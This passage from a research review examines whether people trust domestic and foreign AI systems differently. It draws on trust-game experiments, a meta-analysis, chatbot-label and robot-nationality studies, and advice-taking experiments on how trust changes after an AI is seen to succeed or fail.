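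If these results carry over to AI, people should end up distrusting a domestic and a foreign system equally when both work badly, while a gap in trust between two good systems might last. However, nobody in these experiments was judging software, and the students' goodwill towards foreign people may not extend to foreign chatbots.

### Partners who differ from the rest of their group

In all these games, each group had equal numbers of fair and unfair members, so group membership did not predict conduct. It did in a study by Telga and colleagues, which Duncan and colleagues discuss in both of their papers. White participants in Spain played with Black and White partners. Three of the four partners in each group behaved the same way and the fourth did the opposite, so participants who judged the fourth partner by group would be wrong.

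At first, while every partner returned money half the time, participants trusted Black partners more than White ones, much as Vermue's students had trusted foreigners more. They then learned which Black and White partners behaved differently from the rest of their group, but they learned this less fully for Black partners, even after dozens of rounds with each person. The difference was small and, in some of the experiments, only borderline significant. An earlier experiment with nearly the same design had found that participants did the reverse, treating Black partners as individuals and White partners as a group, but Telga's team could not reproduce that result.

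People place too little trust in a fair member of a mostly unfair outgroup and too much in an unfair member of a mostly fair one. They can therefore misjudge individual outgroup members even when they have no overall preference for their own group.

In other repeated games, participants also start by favoring their own group. *Role of the right temporoparietal junction in intergroup bias in trust decisions* (Fujino, Tei and colleagues, 2019) found that participants invested more in their ingroup. *Trusting the Voice?*, a recent study of how attractive voices affect trust, found the same, at least in the initial investments. Its participants sent no less to outgroup partners than to partners whose group they did not know, which suggests that they were favoring the ingroup rather than penalizing the outgroup.

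### What the meta-analysis can say about groups

The 2025 meta-analysis by Duncan and colleagues pools 404 results from repeated games of all kinds, with more than 8,000 participants. It measures learning as the change in trust from the first round to the last, in standard deviations. For a few studies, it uses the change in ratings from before to after the game instead.

The partner's behavior had by far the largest effect on how trust changed. Each extra 10 percentage points of the multiplied money that a partner returned added about 0.3 standard deviations to the change in trust, for a predicted difference of 3.0 between a partner who returned everything and one who returned nothing. Playing a live human opponent was the only other feature with a significant effect, and it lowered trust over time. Age, gender, continent and the number of rounds had no detectable effect.

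The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers obtained usable data for 56% of the 148 suitable articles, and a standard test pointed to possible publication bias. But the results would have to be enormously distorted for partners' fair or unfair behavior to be unimportant.

Eight of the 68 studies, including those of Vermue, Telga and Fujino, compared ingroup and outgroup partners. The groups were based on characteristics such as nationality, ethnicity and political beliefs. The German experiment is not included because the search for studies ended in November 2021. Duncan and colleagues found no significant effect of group membership on learning. They suggest that people in repeated games attend mostly to the partner's behaviour, so group membership matters less than in one-shot games.

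Partners' behavior may plausibly replace group membership as the basis for trust, but the analysis does not test this, because the change in trust from the first round to the last does not show how large the gap between groups was in either round. Suppose people send 6 tokens to ingroup partners and 5 to outgroup partners in the first round, then 8 and 7 in the last. Trust has risen by 2 tokens for both groups, so group membership has not affected learning, but the bias is as large as it was at the start. The gap could close only if trust in one group changed more than trust in the other, so equal changes are what we would expect if the bias persisted.

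Averaging these studies could also hide bias. Participants initially favoured the ingroup in some studies and the outgroup in others, so the effects could cancel out even if every study contained a strong bias. A better test would sort partners by which group participants favoured at the start, then compare trust in the final rounds. The results of Vermue and colleagues allow something close to this for nationality. In those results, the nationality label stopped affecting trust in untrustworthy partners, but it did not clearly stop affecting trust in trustworthy ones.

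The estimate is also very imprecise. The effect of conduct on learning was 2.62 for ingroup partners and 0.85 higher for outgroup partners, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.86 lower to 2.57 higher. The data are therefore compatible with conduct having about a third less influence on trust in the outgroup than on trust in the ingroup, or nearly twice as much. The eight varied studies did not find a difference, but they are far from showing that none exists.

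The interval excludes a reduction of about two-thirds, which the meta-analysis found for partners with a bad reputation. An outgroup label on a person does not seem to block learning the way a bad personal reputation does. A label such as "developed in China" on an AI system could work like an outgroup label or like a bad reputation.

### A score instead of a history

People often choose a partner they have never dealt with by relying on a score that summarises other people's experience, as buyers do on online marketplaces. Sokolova's *Ingroup Favoritism under Reputation Systems*, presented at a 2025 conference, compares the effect of such a score with that of group membership.

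Participants believe the experimenters have grouped them with people who have similar preferences. They first play several one-shot trust games with members of this group, who treat them well, badly or neutrally, depending on the version of the experiment. They then repeatedly choose between an ingroup partner and an outgroup partner, each with a reputation score. Both the level of the scores and the gap between them vary. Both partners are bots, but participants believe they are people.

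Sokolova predicts that people with good or neutral experiences of their group will choose the ingroup partner when the scores are equal, and sometimes even when the ingroup partner's score is lower. She expects people whose own group has let them down to avoid the ingroup partner. Her conference abstract gives only these hypotheses, with no results.

Researchers could still use this design to measure how much performance people will give up to stay with their own group, which the other games don't show. If participants chose an ingroup partner with a score of 70 over an outgroup partner with 75, but not over one with 80, group membership would be worth between 5 and 10 points to them. The accountant who prefers a domestic assistant until the foreign one is five percentage points more accurate is making the same kind of trade-off.

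### How the games differ from ordinary use

The use of programmed partners may be less of a problem when applying these results to AI than to human relationships. A person often becomes more trustworthy when trusted, or exploits the trust, while most of the programmed partners kept to a fixed pattern. A chatbot's accuracy doesn't usually depend on whether the user trusts it either, so a partner who repays 75% of the time regardless is a reasonable substitute for a chatbot in this respect. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot, which makes part of the user's experience out of date, and the partners in the German and British games never changed in this way.

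The games are also short. Duncan and colleagues restricted their meta-analysis to repeated interactions on a single day, so it contains no evidence on whether people keep what they have learned. In their report on the German experiment, they note that the benefits of contact between groups seem to last a month or more, while the effects of attempts to reduce implicit bias tend to wear off within days. They did not test how long their own result lasts.

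Feedback in the games is immediate and clear because the partner either returns the money or doesn't. Duncan and colleagues point out that bias fell more in earlier studies when partners were clearly fair or clearly unfair than when they repaid half the time, perhaps because ambiguous conduct leaves people more room to rely on what they already believed. Someone using a chatbot may not find out for months, or ever, that an answer was wrong.

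Finally, Vermue's students could not permanently avoid a partner. They could send an untrustworthy partner nothing, but the same partner came back later in the game and they had to decide again. By contrast, Chang, Abascal and Baldassarri (2026), in *Trust over repeated interactions*, let White American adults choose the group of their next partner. Those who had just met an untrustworthy Latino partner were less likely to pick another Latino. If users react to a foreign AI system in the same way, some will stop using it after one bad answer.

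## Experiments that give an AI system a nationality or a group

A few experiments have given an AI system or a robot a nationality, or some other group membership, and measured how people respond. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest to ordinary use of AI. Before using a new chatbot, American adults trusted its intentions slightly less if they believed it was Chinese, but they trusted its ability no less. The participants then debated the chatbot, so the experiment also tested whether this early distrust made them resist its arguments.

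### One chatbot under two names

Liu and colleagues analyzed data from 403 people who took part in April 2026. Each person saw one of two statements, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid", and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, so nobody could choose the midpoint. Participants then read that a chatbot was American or Chinese and rated their trust in it. The chatbot, which was GPT-4o under both labels, then argued against the participant's position over three rounds of written debate.

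Participants who read about the American chatbot gave higher ratings of human-like trust than those who read about the Chinese one (d = 0.26). If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the one who read about the American chatbot will have given the higher rating about 57% of the time.

The debate moved the average participant from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale where 100 means full agreement with the chatbot's side, and labelling the chatbot Chinese or American made no detectable difference to the size of the shift. Liu and colleagues also had another AI model score all 1,209 messages that participants wrote, without showing it the labels. Participants who thought they were debating a Chinese system conceded points about as often as the others and moved their stated position towards the chatbot's at about the same pace. Only ten messages disparaged the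 chatbot or its origin, six of the 666 sent to the "Chinese" chatbot and four of the 543 sent to the "American" one.

Part of the ten-point shift may not be persuasion. Every participant started on the opposite side of the scale from the chatbot, and someone who starts at 0 and answers a little inconsistently can only move up, toward the chatbot's side. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without a debate, which would have shown how much of the shift came from this. The problem is the same under both labels, so it can't explain why they produced similar results, but there may have been less persuasion for the Chinese label to reduce.

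### How large an effect the experiment can rule out

Liu and colleagues added an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can easily miss a real effect, so it can't show that a label has no effect. They tested whether the label's effect on attitude change was smaller than 0.28 standard deviations in either direction, a threshold they chose because it was the smallest difference their sample could reliably detect. The result was significant (p = 0.037), so the true effect is probably smaller than that.

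The Chinese label could still have an effect that matters. The average shift of 10.4 points was 0.59 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 18 points and the equivalence threshold is about 5 points. The test rules out a label effect that halves the chatbot's persuasiveness, but a label that reduced the shift by two or three points would still count as equivalent to no effect.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data on attitude change were about 12 times as probable if the label made no difference as if it made some difference. Someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of no difference at about 92%. For the debates about surveillance alone, the factor was only 3.5. This much weaker evidence matters because one would most expect Americans to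 resist a Chinese chatbot on a political topic.

The Bayes factor method used here favours "no difference" when the true effect is small, because its alternative hypothesis gives a lot of weight to large effects. The same method gives odds of only about 1.5 to 1 that the gap in human-like trust is real. The ordinary significance test gives stronger evidence for the gap (p = 0.009). But if the factor of 12 counts as strong evidence that the label didn't affect persuasion, the evidence for a trust gap is weak by the same standard.

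After the debate, Liu and colleagues excluded 40 of the original 443 people because they could not recall the chatbot's name or country. The results therefore describe people who noticed the label, which probably has less effect on users who pay little attention to where a chatbot comes from. The exclusions may also have made the two groups less comparable. The final sample had 181 people in the American condition and 222 in the Chinese one. If the conditions started out equal in size, nearly everyone excluded came from the American condition, perhaps because a Chinese chatbot is more memorable. The exclusions would then have removed the least attentive people mainly from the American group. Some of the imbalance could also be due to chance in the random assignment.

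### Why distrust might not reduce persuasion

People trusted the Chinese chatbot's intentions less but were equally open to its arguments, possibly because they had little to lose. A reader can judge an argument about social media on its merits without knowing whether its author is honest. An accountant deciding whether to paste a client's finances into a foreign assistant can't judge the risk that way, because it depends on what the company does with the data afterwards. Persuasion is therefore a poor measure of reliance, and the experiment doesn't show that people would depend equally on both systems when a bad outcome would hurt them.

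Liu and colleagues also point out that neither statement touched on trade, Taiwan or any other issue on which the two countries clash, and that the chatbot was always polite. They contrast their result with an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which a language model became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Americans may be more hostile to the other party than to a foreign country. It is also possible that a warning about bias gives people a reason to discount an argument, whereas a country of origin only suggests that there might be one.

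The labels may also have been weaker than those on real products. "ZhengheAI" was an invented brand with no history, while many people have read about DeepSeek's censorship or its handling of data. And because GPT-4o wrote all the text, participants didn't see the style or values of a system trained by a Chinese company.

Liu and colleagues did not measure trust again after the debate, so we don't know whether the gap in human-like trust survived it. Their closest measure was a rating, taken after the debate, of how objective the chatbot had been. The American chatbot did not score significantly higher than the Chinese one (p = 0.216), although the equivalence test narrowly failed to rule out a difference of 0.28 (p = 0.063). We would expect this result if a few minutes of reasonable conversation had closed the gap, but they measured objectivity only once, so the ratings might not have differed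 before the debate either.

If ingroup bias caused the initial gap in trust, the gap should be wider among people with more collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation. Participants' scores on a collective narcissism questionnaire made no difference to the gap (p = 0.954), and an equivalence test ruled out anything more than a small effect. This fits a general wariness about Chinese technology, which people without much national pride could share, somewhat better than it fits ingroup bias. The evidence is not conclusive, because a person can feel attached to their country without being defensive about it.

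In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more human-like trust in it, meaning they rated its intentions more highly, changed their minds less. The researchers suggest that people who believe a foreign system is sincere may see it as a sincere agent of a rival country. They present this as a hypothesis for later studies, which is appropriate because the pattern appeared in only one of four conditions and the test for a difference between conditions was borderline (p = 0.050).

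### Domestic AI for domestic questions

*The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found a difference in competence trust that depends on the subject, whereas Liu and colleagues found no difference. In four studies, consumers were more likely to adopt content from a domestic AI system than from a foreign one when the content concerned their own country, but they had no preference when it concerned foreign countries. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that domestic AI handles domestic matters better. The preference weakened when there was an effort to adapt the foreign system to the local market.

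The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues' questionnaire covered the chatbot's general ability, and people can think two systems are equally capable overall while expecting each to be better at some things. The accountant might consider the Chinese assistant just as good at arithmetic and still doubt that it knows the American tax code.

Such a doubt can be reasonable. A domestic company probably has more local text to train on, more local users to complain about mistakes, and more to lose if its product gets local law wrong. The pattern of results also suggests that people were thinking about the task. Someone who simply favoured their own country's product would prefer it for foreign topics too, and would not care much whether the foreign company had localised its system.

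Even so, people can overestimate how much they can infer from a model's origin. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two questionnaires on morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American language models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a slight difference. A Chinese user who chose a Chinese model expecting it to share Chinese values would therefore have been mostly wrong. The questionnaires don't test knowledge of local law, prices or place names, which a domestic model could still know better.

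The lack of a preference for foreign topics is hard to interpret without knowing which countries the topics concerned. If people believe that each system knows its own country best, an American should prefer the Chinese system for a question about China. If the foreign topics in these studies concerned the country that made the foreign AI, a liking for the domestic product may have offset that preference. If the topics concerned third countries, neither system had a home advantage, and the belief predicts no preference. A clearer test would ask people in two countries how accurate they expect each system to be on topics about both countries and a third, then compare their answers with the systems' actual accuracy.

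### Trust games with ingroup and outgroup machines

In *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, Sun, Xu and Xu (2024) used the trust game to study trust in AI agents. They ran one study in a laboratory in China and another online with a sample representative of the United States, each with 160 participants. The AI agent belonged either to the participant's ingroup or to an outgroup, and was either humanoid or non-humanoid. Participants trusted ingroup agents more than outgroup agents, and humanoid agents more than non-humanoid agents.

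According to the abstract, these differences were statistically significant, but it doesn't give their size or explain what made an agent a member of the ingroup. If the groups were nations, the study would test home preference on both sides, which the experiment by Liu and colleagues did not. If the researchers created the groups for the experiment, we could learn less from the result about American and Chinese products. In games between people, groups created this way have produced more discrimination than nationality has.

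The American study also reported that an emotional connection with the agent was one step in producing trust. This resembles goodwill trust more than competence trust, as one would expect in a game where the only question is whether the other side will give money back. But the statistical link can't establish which came first. People may have felt closer to an agent because they had decided to send it more money.

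Neither of these designs can show whether people reward a domestic system or penalise a foreign one, since each compares only two groups. Cheng's 2026 seminar abstract, *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, describes an experiment that adds a third. Participants judge the same model with the same performance, which the researchers attribute to the participants' own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. If people rate the open-source model about as highly as the domestic one, they are penalising the rival, and if they rate it about as low as the rival's, they are rewarding the domestic one. The comparison isn't perfect, because some people trust open-source software for reasons unrelated to nationality.

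According to the abstract, people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities, but it includes no figures or separate results for the three labels. It also describes a survey experiment where messages about technological threats from abroad lowered positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. That would mean a label's effect depends on recent news, so a gap measured one month might not hold the next.

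People seem to support a foreign technology less when a rival country owns it, at least on questions of policy. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster by Zhang and Zu, reports a pilot survey of 199 Americans on whether the government should encourage or restrict the use of a popular technology. Support averaged 3.5 for domestic technology, about 3.1 if a friendly country owned it and about 2.8 if a competitor did, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The difference between friendly and competitor countries was only borderline significant. The survey measured views on policy, and a person can favour restricting a foreign chatbot while trusting its answers.

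*An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026) registers a plan for another experiment, without results. Participants would act as employers and choose between workers, including AI workers that do or don't share a group with them. The workers' productivity would stay fixed while their relative prices varied from round to round. The price difference at which an employer gives up the ingroup AI would show how much they value group membership, as the reputation scores do in Sokolova's design. The design would work well for studying nationality because it separates a preference for one's own group from a belief that its products are better.

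### Robots called Armin and Arman

Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, asked people to evaluate a humanoid robot whose name and place of production marked it as belonging to their own national group or another. According to *Robot prejudice*, Jarrett's (2012) report on the study for the British Psychological Society, the participants were 78 German students who believed they were helping to improve a prototype. They all saw the same pictures, but half read that the robot was called Armin and came from Germany, and the other half that it was called Arman and came from a Turkish university.

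The students rated Armin as warmer, as having more of a mind and as better designed. They also felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it. The pictures were the same, so the label must have caused these differences, even in the design ratings.

This effect is broader than the one Liu and colleagues found, but the reasoning has the same gap, because only Germans took part. Turkish students might also have expected a German robot to be better designed, since German engineering has a good reputation in many countries. That reputation less obviously explains why the robot seemed warmer or to have more of a mind, so those ratings are better evidence of ingroup feeling. Jarrett notes that the researchers did not measure the students' prejudice towards Turkish people, so the study can't show whether prejudice was connected to the ratings. With about 39 students per robot, the study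 could reliably detect only differences of more than about 0.6 standard deviations, and studies of that size tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

An arbitrary group is a purer test than a nationality of whether membership alone affects people's opinions, because a country name always carries some information about a product. Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011), in *Minimal group*, presented the humanoid robot NAO to 45 participants as a member of either their ingroup or an outgroup. Participants rated the ingroup robot more positively and saw it as more human-like. They also became more willing to interact with robots in general. So shared membership can apparently make people like a machine even when they learn nothing about how well it works. The sample was small, though, and the finding needs a larger replication before anyone builds on it.

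Neither robot study measured trust or reliance directly. Participants had nothing to lose when they evaluated the robots, and being willing to live with a robot shown in a picture is different from letting it make a decision.

### Machines with American and Japanese faces

de Melo, Terada and Santos (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, did put something at stake, and they tested people in two countries. They recruited 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan to play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Cooperating therefore exposes a player to exploitation, much as sending money does in a trust game. Points counted towards a $30 lottery.

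Participants believed their partner was either another person or an autonomous machine, but a script controlled every partner. It defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. Each partner had an on-screen face that looked typically American or Japanese.

When their partner's face came from the other culture, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with partners presented as human and 34% with machines. They treated humans and machines alike when the face came from their own culture. De Melo and colleagues conclude that people treat machines as an outgroup by default, and that a shared culture can offset this.

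This does not establish that people favour machines from their own culture over machines from another, although the researchers describe it that way. They compared humans with machines separately for each kind of face. Average cooperation with same-culture partners was about 37% for both humans and machines. Cooperation with other-culture machines was about three percentage points lower, a difference no larger than the statistical error in the comparison. More than half of the seven-point gap between other-culture humans and other-culture machines arose because participants cooperated more with humans from the other culture (41%) than with humans from their own (37%). The Dutch and British students in the earlier trust games showed the same tendency. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people may overcompensate with foreigners to avoid seeming prejudiced and see no need to do so with machines.

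The partner's facial expressions had a much larger effect. Some partners looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the participant, while others did the reverse. Participants cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the first group and 29% with the second, and these figures were nearly the same for both kinds of face. When a machine from the other culture showed the cooperative expressions, participants no longer cooperated significantly less with it than with a human.

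All the partners followed the same strategy, so participants were responding to apparent intentions. This suggests that signs of a machine's intentions can outweigh its apparent nationality, at least within 20 rounds. It is also a reason for caution, because a company can design a friendly expression without making the product more trustworthy. An AI assistant that apologises charmingly for its mistakes might gain goodwill trust that its conduct doesn't justify.

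### Goodwill more than competence?

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a national label affects goodwill trust more than competence trust. Huang and colleagues' survey of Chinese users is consistent with this, since the domestic system's lead was larger on affective than on cognitive trust. The pattern is plausible because a company's home country gives people a reason to wonder whose interests a system serves, but less reason to doubt its competence.

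However, the wording of the experiment may have produced some of the contrast. In both versions, participants read that the chatbot was state-of-the-art and at the forefront of its country's AI research, but they read nothing comparable about honesty or privacy. They therefore had an explicit claim to go on when they rated its ability, but little besides the country label when they rated its intentions. A plainer description might have produced a gap in competence trust as well. Researchers could test this by adding a favourable statement about data protection to both versions and checking whether the gap in human-like trust disappears.

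The other experiments also suggest that labels can affect how competent people think a machine is. *The Domestic AI Advantage* found a difference in perceived competence on domestic topics, and the German students thought the German robot was better designed. Labels may affect beliefs about competence mainly when the country seems relevant to the task, and beliefs about intentions in a wider range of cases. This fits the results so far, but they come from a few experiments that used different questions, machines and populations.

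The table shows what each experiment found. "None reported" in the last column means that the study's summary includes no outcome that stayed the same.

| Study | Design | Sample | What the label changed | What it did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Debate with one chatbot under an American or a Chinese label | 403 American adults | Human-like trust before the debate, lower for the "Chinese" chatbot (d = 0.26) | Functionality trust and, as far as the study could detect, attitude change |
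| *The Domestic AI Advantage* | Content from a domestic or a foreign AI system | Consumers, in four studies | Adoption of content about the person's own country | Adoption of content about foreign countries |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust games with ingroup and outgroup AI agents | 160 people in China and 160 in the United States | Trust, higher for ingroup agents (no effect size in the abstract) | None reported |
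| *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* | One model attributed to the home nation, a rival or an open-source community | No figure in the abstract | Evaluations of the model (no figures) | None reported |
| Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt | Identical pictures of a robot with a German or a Turkish name and origin | 78 German students | Ratings of warmth, mind and design, felt closeness, willingness to live with it | None reported |
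| Kuchenbrandt and colleagues | A robot presented as an ingroup or an outgroup member | 45 people | Overall evaluation, human-likeness, willingness to interact with robots | None reported |
| de Melo and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma with a human or a machine that had an American or a Japanese face | 945 people in the United States and Japan | The gap in cooperation between humans and machines, which appeared only with other-culture faces | Average cooperation across humans and machines |

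## How people adjust their trust in an AI system after seeing it succeed and fail

Most experiments with national labels measured what people thought of a system before they had any evidence of its accuracy. Other experiments leave out the label and vary the accuracy. Participants use an AI system for several rounds and find out when it was right, while researchers track how closely trust follows the system's record. These experiments test AI directly, but none of the systems had a nationality, so applying the results to a gap in trust between domestic and foreign AI is an inference.

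### The advice-taking experiment

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question and rates their confidence in the answer. The participant then sees the AI system's answer, keeps or changes their own, and learns which answer was correct. This repeats for five to fifty rounds. In some versions, the participant chooses between answering alone and letting the AI answer.

Researchers measure reliance in several ways. Agreement is how often a participant's final answer matches the AI's. Switching is how often a participant who disagreed at first changes to the AI's answer. Switching is more informative because agreement also counts rounds where the participant had the same answer as the AI from the start. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its answer when it is right.

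How often a person agrees with an AI isn't enough to show how much they overrely or underrely on it. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 two-option questions and a person follows its answer on 90 of the 100. The person's score depends on which 10 answers they reject.

| The ten rejected answers | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Person's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 70 | 20 | 80 |
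| A random ten | 63 | 27 | 66 |
| All right | 60 | 30 | 60 |

If an AI gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a person who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would score 70 by following every answer. Following a random 70 and choosing the opposite for the other 30 would give an average score of only 58. Agreeing 90% of the time with a system that is right 70% of the time is therefore not necessarily overtrust. To tell whether it is, researchers have to ask the person how accurate they expect the system to be.

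### Trust follows the record when people can see it

Early research on trust in computers produced conflicting results. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people trust a computer less than would be rational. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation". Several teams, including Yin and colleagues in 2019, found that people rely more on a system when they read that it is more accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and notes that the advice came in fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no cue. A chatbot can argue for its answer, which might expose its errors or hide them.

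In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment), and it argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it, whether or not that answer was correct. The advisor was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched answers.

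| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Participant's confidence before the fifth conversation | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after a half-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students, half with feedback) | Yes | High | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
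| 3 | No | High | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (US adults, AI advisor) | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4 (US adults, human advisor) | Yes | High | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

Where participants learned the correct answers, they relied much more on a model with a good record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback was responsible, because the researchers assigned it at random. (The percentages in the table for experiment 3 leave out a version in which the AI merely stated an answer. Fewer people switched in that version, but feedback mattered in much the same way.)

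The third experiment also shows that a good record can lead people to accept wrong advice. In the final round, the model argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. After four rounds of good advice with feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer. They overrelied on the model in that round, although it was reasonable to expect it to be right again.

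Participants in the second experiment somewhat resisted false claims, even without feedback. In the first four conversations, those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 83% of the time when it was always right and 53% when it was always wrong. But this resistance did not carry over to the fifth conversation. Apparently, rejecting an answer reduced later reliance on the system only if people also found out that they had been right to reject it.

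These models differ from an ordinary assistant because the researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to state falsehoods. Few commercial assistants are wrong every time, so the model that was right half the time is more realistic. In the fourth experiment, its record reduced switching from 90% to 55%.

### How fast expectations change

In the first experiment, participants who disagreed with the always-wrong model switched 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, after feedback on three wrong answers. If switching reflects what participants expected of the model, this drop implies a learning rate of about 0.15, close to the 0.16 that Duncan and colleagues estimated for trust between people. But each percentage is based on only about 18 people, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

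*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which people stated their expectations directly, and those expectations changed more slowly. The participants, 240 American adults, worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, with ten rounds of each. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants decided whether to use the AI, saw whether it was right even if they had answered on their own, and rated the chance from 0 to 100 that it would be right next time.

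Before each task, participants also stated what they would expect after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. Biswas and colleagues used these predictions to calculate how much a Bayesian learner with the same starting belief would change its belief after each result. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as their own predictions implied they should (0.52 of the Bayesian change).

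That average combines two kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 rounds and found that participants didn't change their rating 67.3% of the time. When they did, the change was nearly as large as the Bayesian one (0.949). That figure probably overstates how well participants learned, because it excludes every time their trust changed too little to alter their rating.

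In the reanalysis, ratings changed in only a third of rounds. When they did, they moved by about 19% of the gap between the rating and the outcome, so the average learning rate was about 0.06. As a rough comparison, a difference in trust between two equally accurate systems takes about 11 rounds to halve at that rate, and four at the rate Duncan and colleagues found.

People may learn something about an AI's accuracy without changing their rating. A participant whose expectation rises from 70 to 72 may leave the slider where it is, and someone who has already moved it twenty times may stop bothering. But some unchanged ratings do seem to reflect a failure to learn. Participants who never moved their rating in 30 rounds were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy at the start of a task and just as far away at the end. The others started equally far off and ended about 21 points away,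 so even they remained poorly calibrated after ten rounds of perfect feedback.

Jones and colleagues may have seen faster learning because they began with four questions that participants had answered with great confidence, half of them wrongly, which made the model's right and wrong answers memorable. They also measured switching, which can change even if a person's rating on a slider would not. Biswas and colleagues found that people who expected more of the AI used it more, but that people who were confident in their own ability used it less even when they expected the same accuracy from it, so reliance doesn't depend only on the AI's record.

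### Whether failures count for more

People quickly lose trust in an AI system when it makes mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy, according to the review by Everett and colleagues. Jones and colleagues similarly conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose it, rather than building trust from a low start. In their fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time in the first conversation, before it had a track record.

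A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it even if people don't give failures extra weight. A person who expects an AI to be right 85% of the time is more surprised by a failure than by a success. Under a learning rule with the same rate for successes and failures, one failure would lower that person's trust by almost six times as much as one success would raise it. To show that failures have a special effect, researchers have to compare failures and successes that are equally surprising.

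In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that participants were slightly less likely to change their ratings after a success than after a failure (odds ratio 0.88), controlling for how far the outcome was from what they expected. People may react more strongly to failure, but the difference could also arise because someone whose rating is already near 100 has little room to raise it.

In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, the weight people gave to failures relative to successes depended on how the AI behaved. The AI stated its confidence in each answer, and it was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others. Participants gave more weight to whichever errors were most useful for learning how to interpret its confidence. The effect of a failure relative to a success may therefore not be fixed.

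It is also unclear whether a good record can raise trust much. Jones and colleagues found no significant increase in reliance on the always-right AI between the first conversation and the last (83% to 90%). But about 80% of the answers the AI argued for in the first conversations were true, compared with half in the last, which made it harder for the AI to persuade people in the last ones. When they compared conversations with the same share of true answers, reliance rose from 74% to 90%. This increase was barely significant (p = 0.041), and they had not planned the comparison.

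How failures affect the gap in trust between domestic and foreign AI systems depends on whether people react more strongly to one system's failures than to the other's, but none of these experiments compared these reactions.

### Early errors and recovery

Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues changed about 37% of their ratings in each of the first three rounds of a task, compared with 29% to 33% in later rounds. First impressions may matter more, but a sensible learner would also change less as evidence accumulates, and participants may have become tired of adjusting the slider.

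None of this shows that an early error does more lasting damage than a late one. The learning rule with a fixed rate predicts that a late error does more damage, because each new outcome reduces the influence of older ones. For a Bayesian learner who assumes that the system's accuracy is constant, the order makes no difference. Researchers could test these predictions by giving people the same successes and failures in different orders and comparing their trust at the end.

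There is also little evidence on how trust recovers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who used the always-wrong model never saw it become reliable, so the results can't show how long that takes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of how people judge changes to an AI system, cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that simply notifying users of an update can help repair trust after failures. This makes sense, since an update gives users a reason to discount earlier failures, but it also means that a company could regain trust by announcing an update that fixed nothing.

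### Why learning is harder outside the laboratory

In ordinary use, people rarely get feedback on whether an AI system's answers are correct, and Jones and colleagues list several reasons why. People mostly ask AI systems about things they don't already know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides a bad cover letter. Some questions about history, politics or relationships never get a definite answer.

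Users need feedback because they are poor at recognising wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct after reading its explanation. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, people gave the correct one the higher estimate only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

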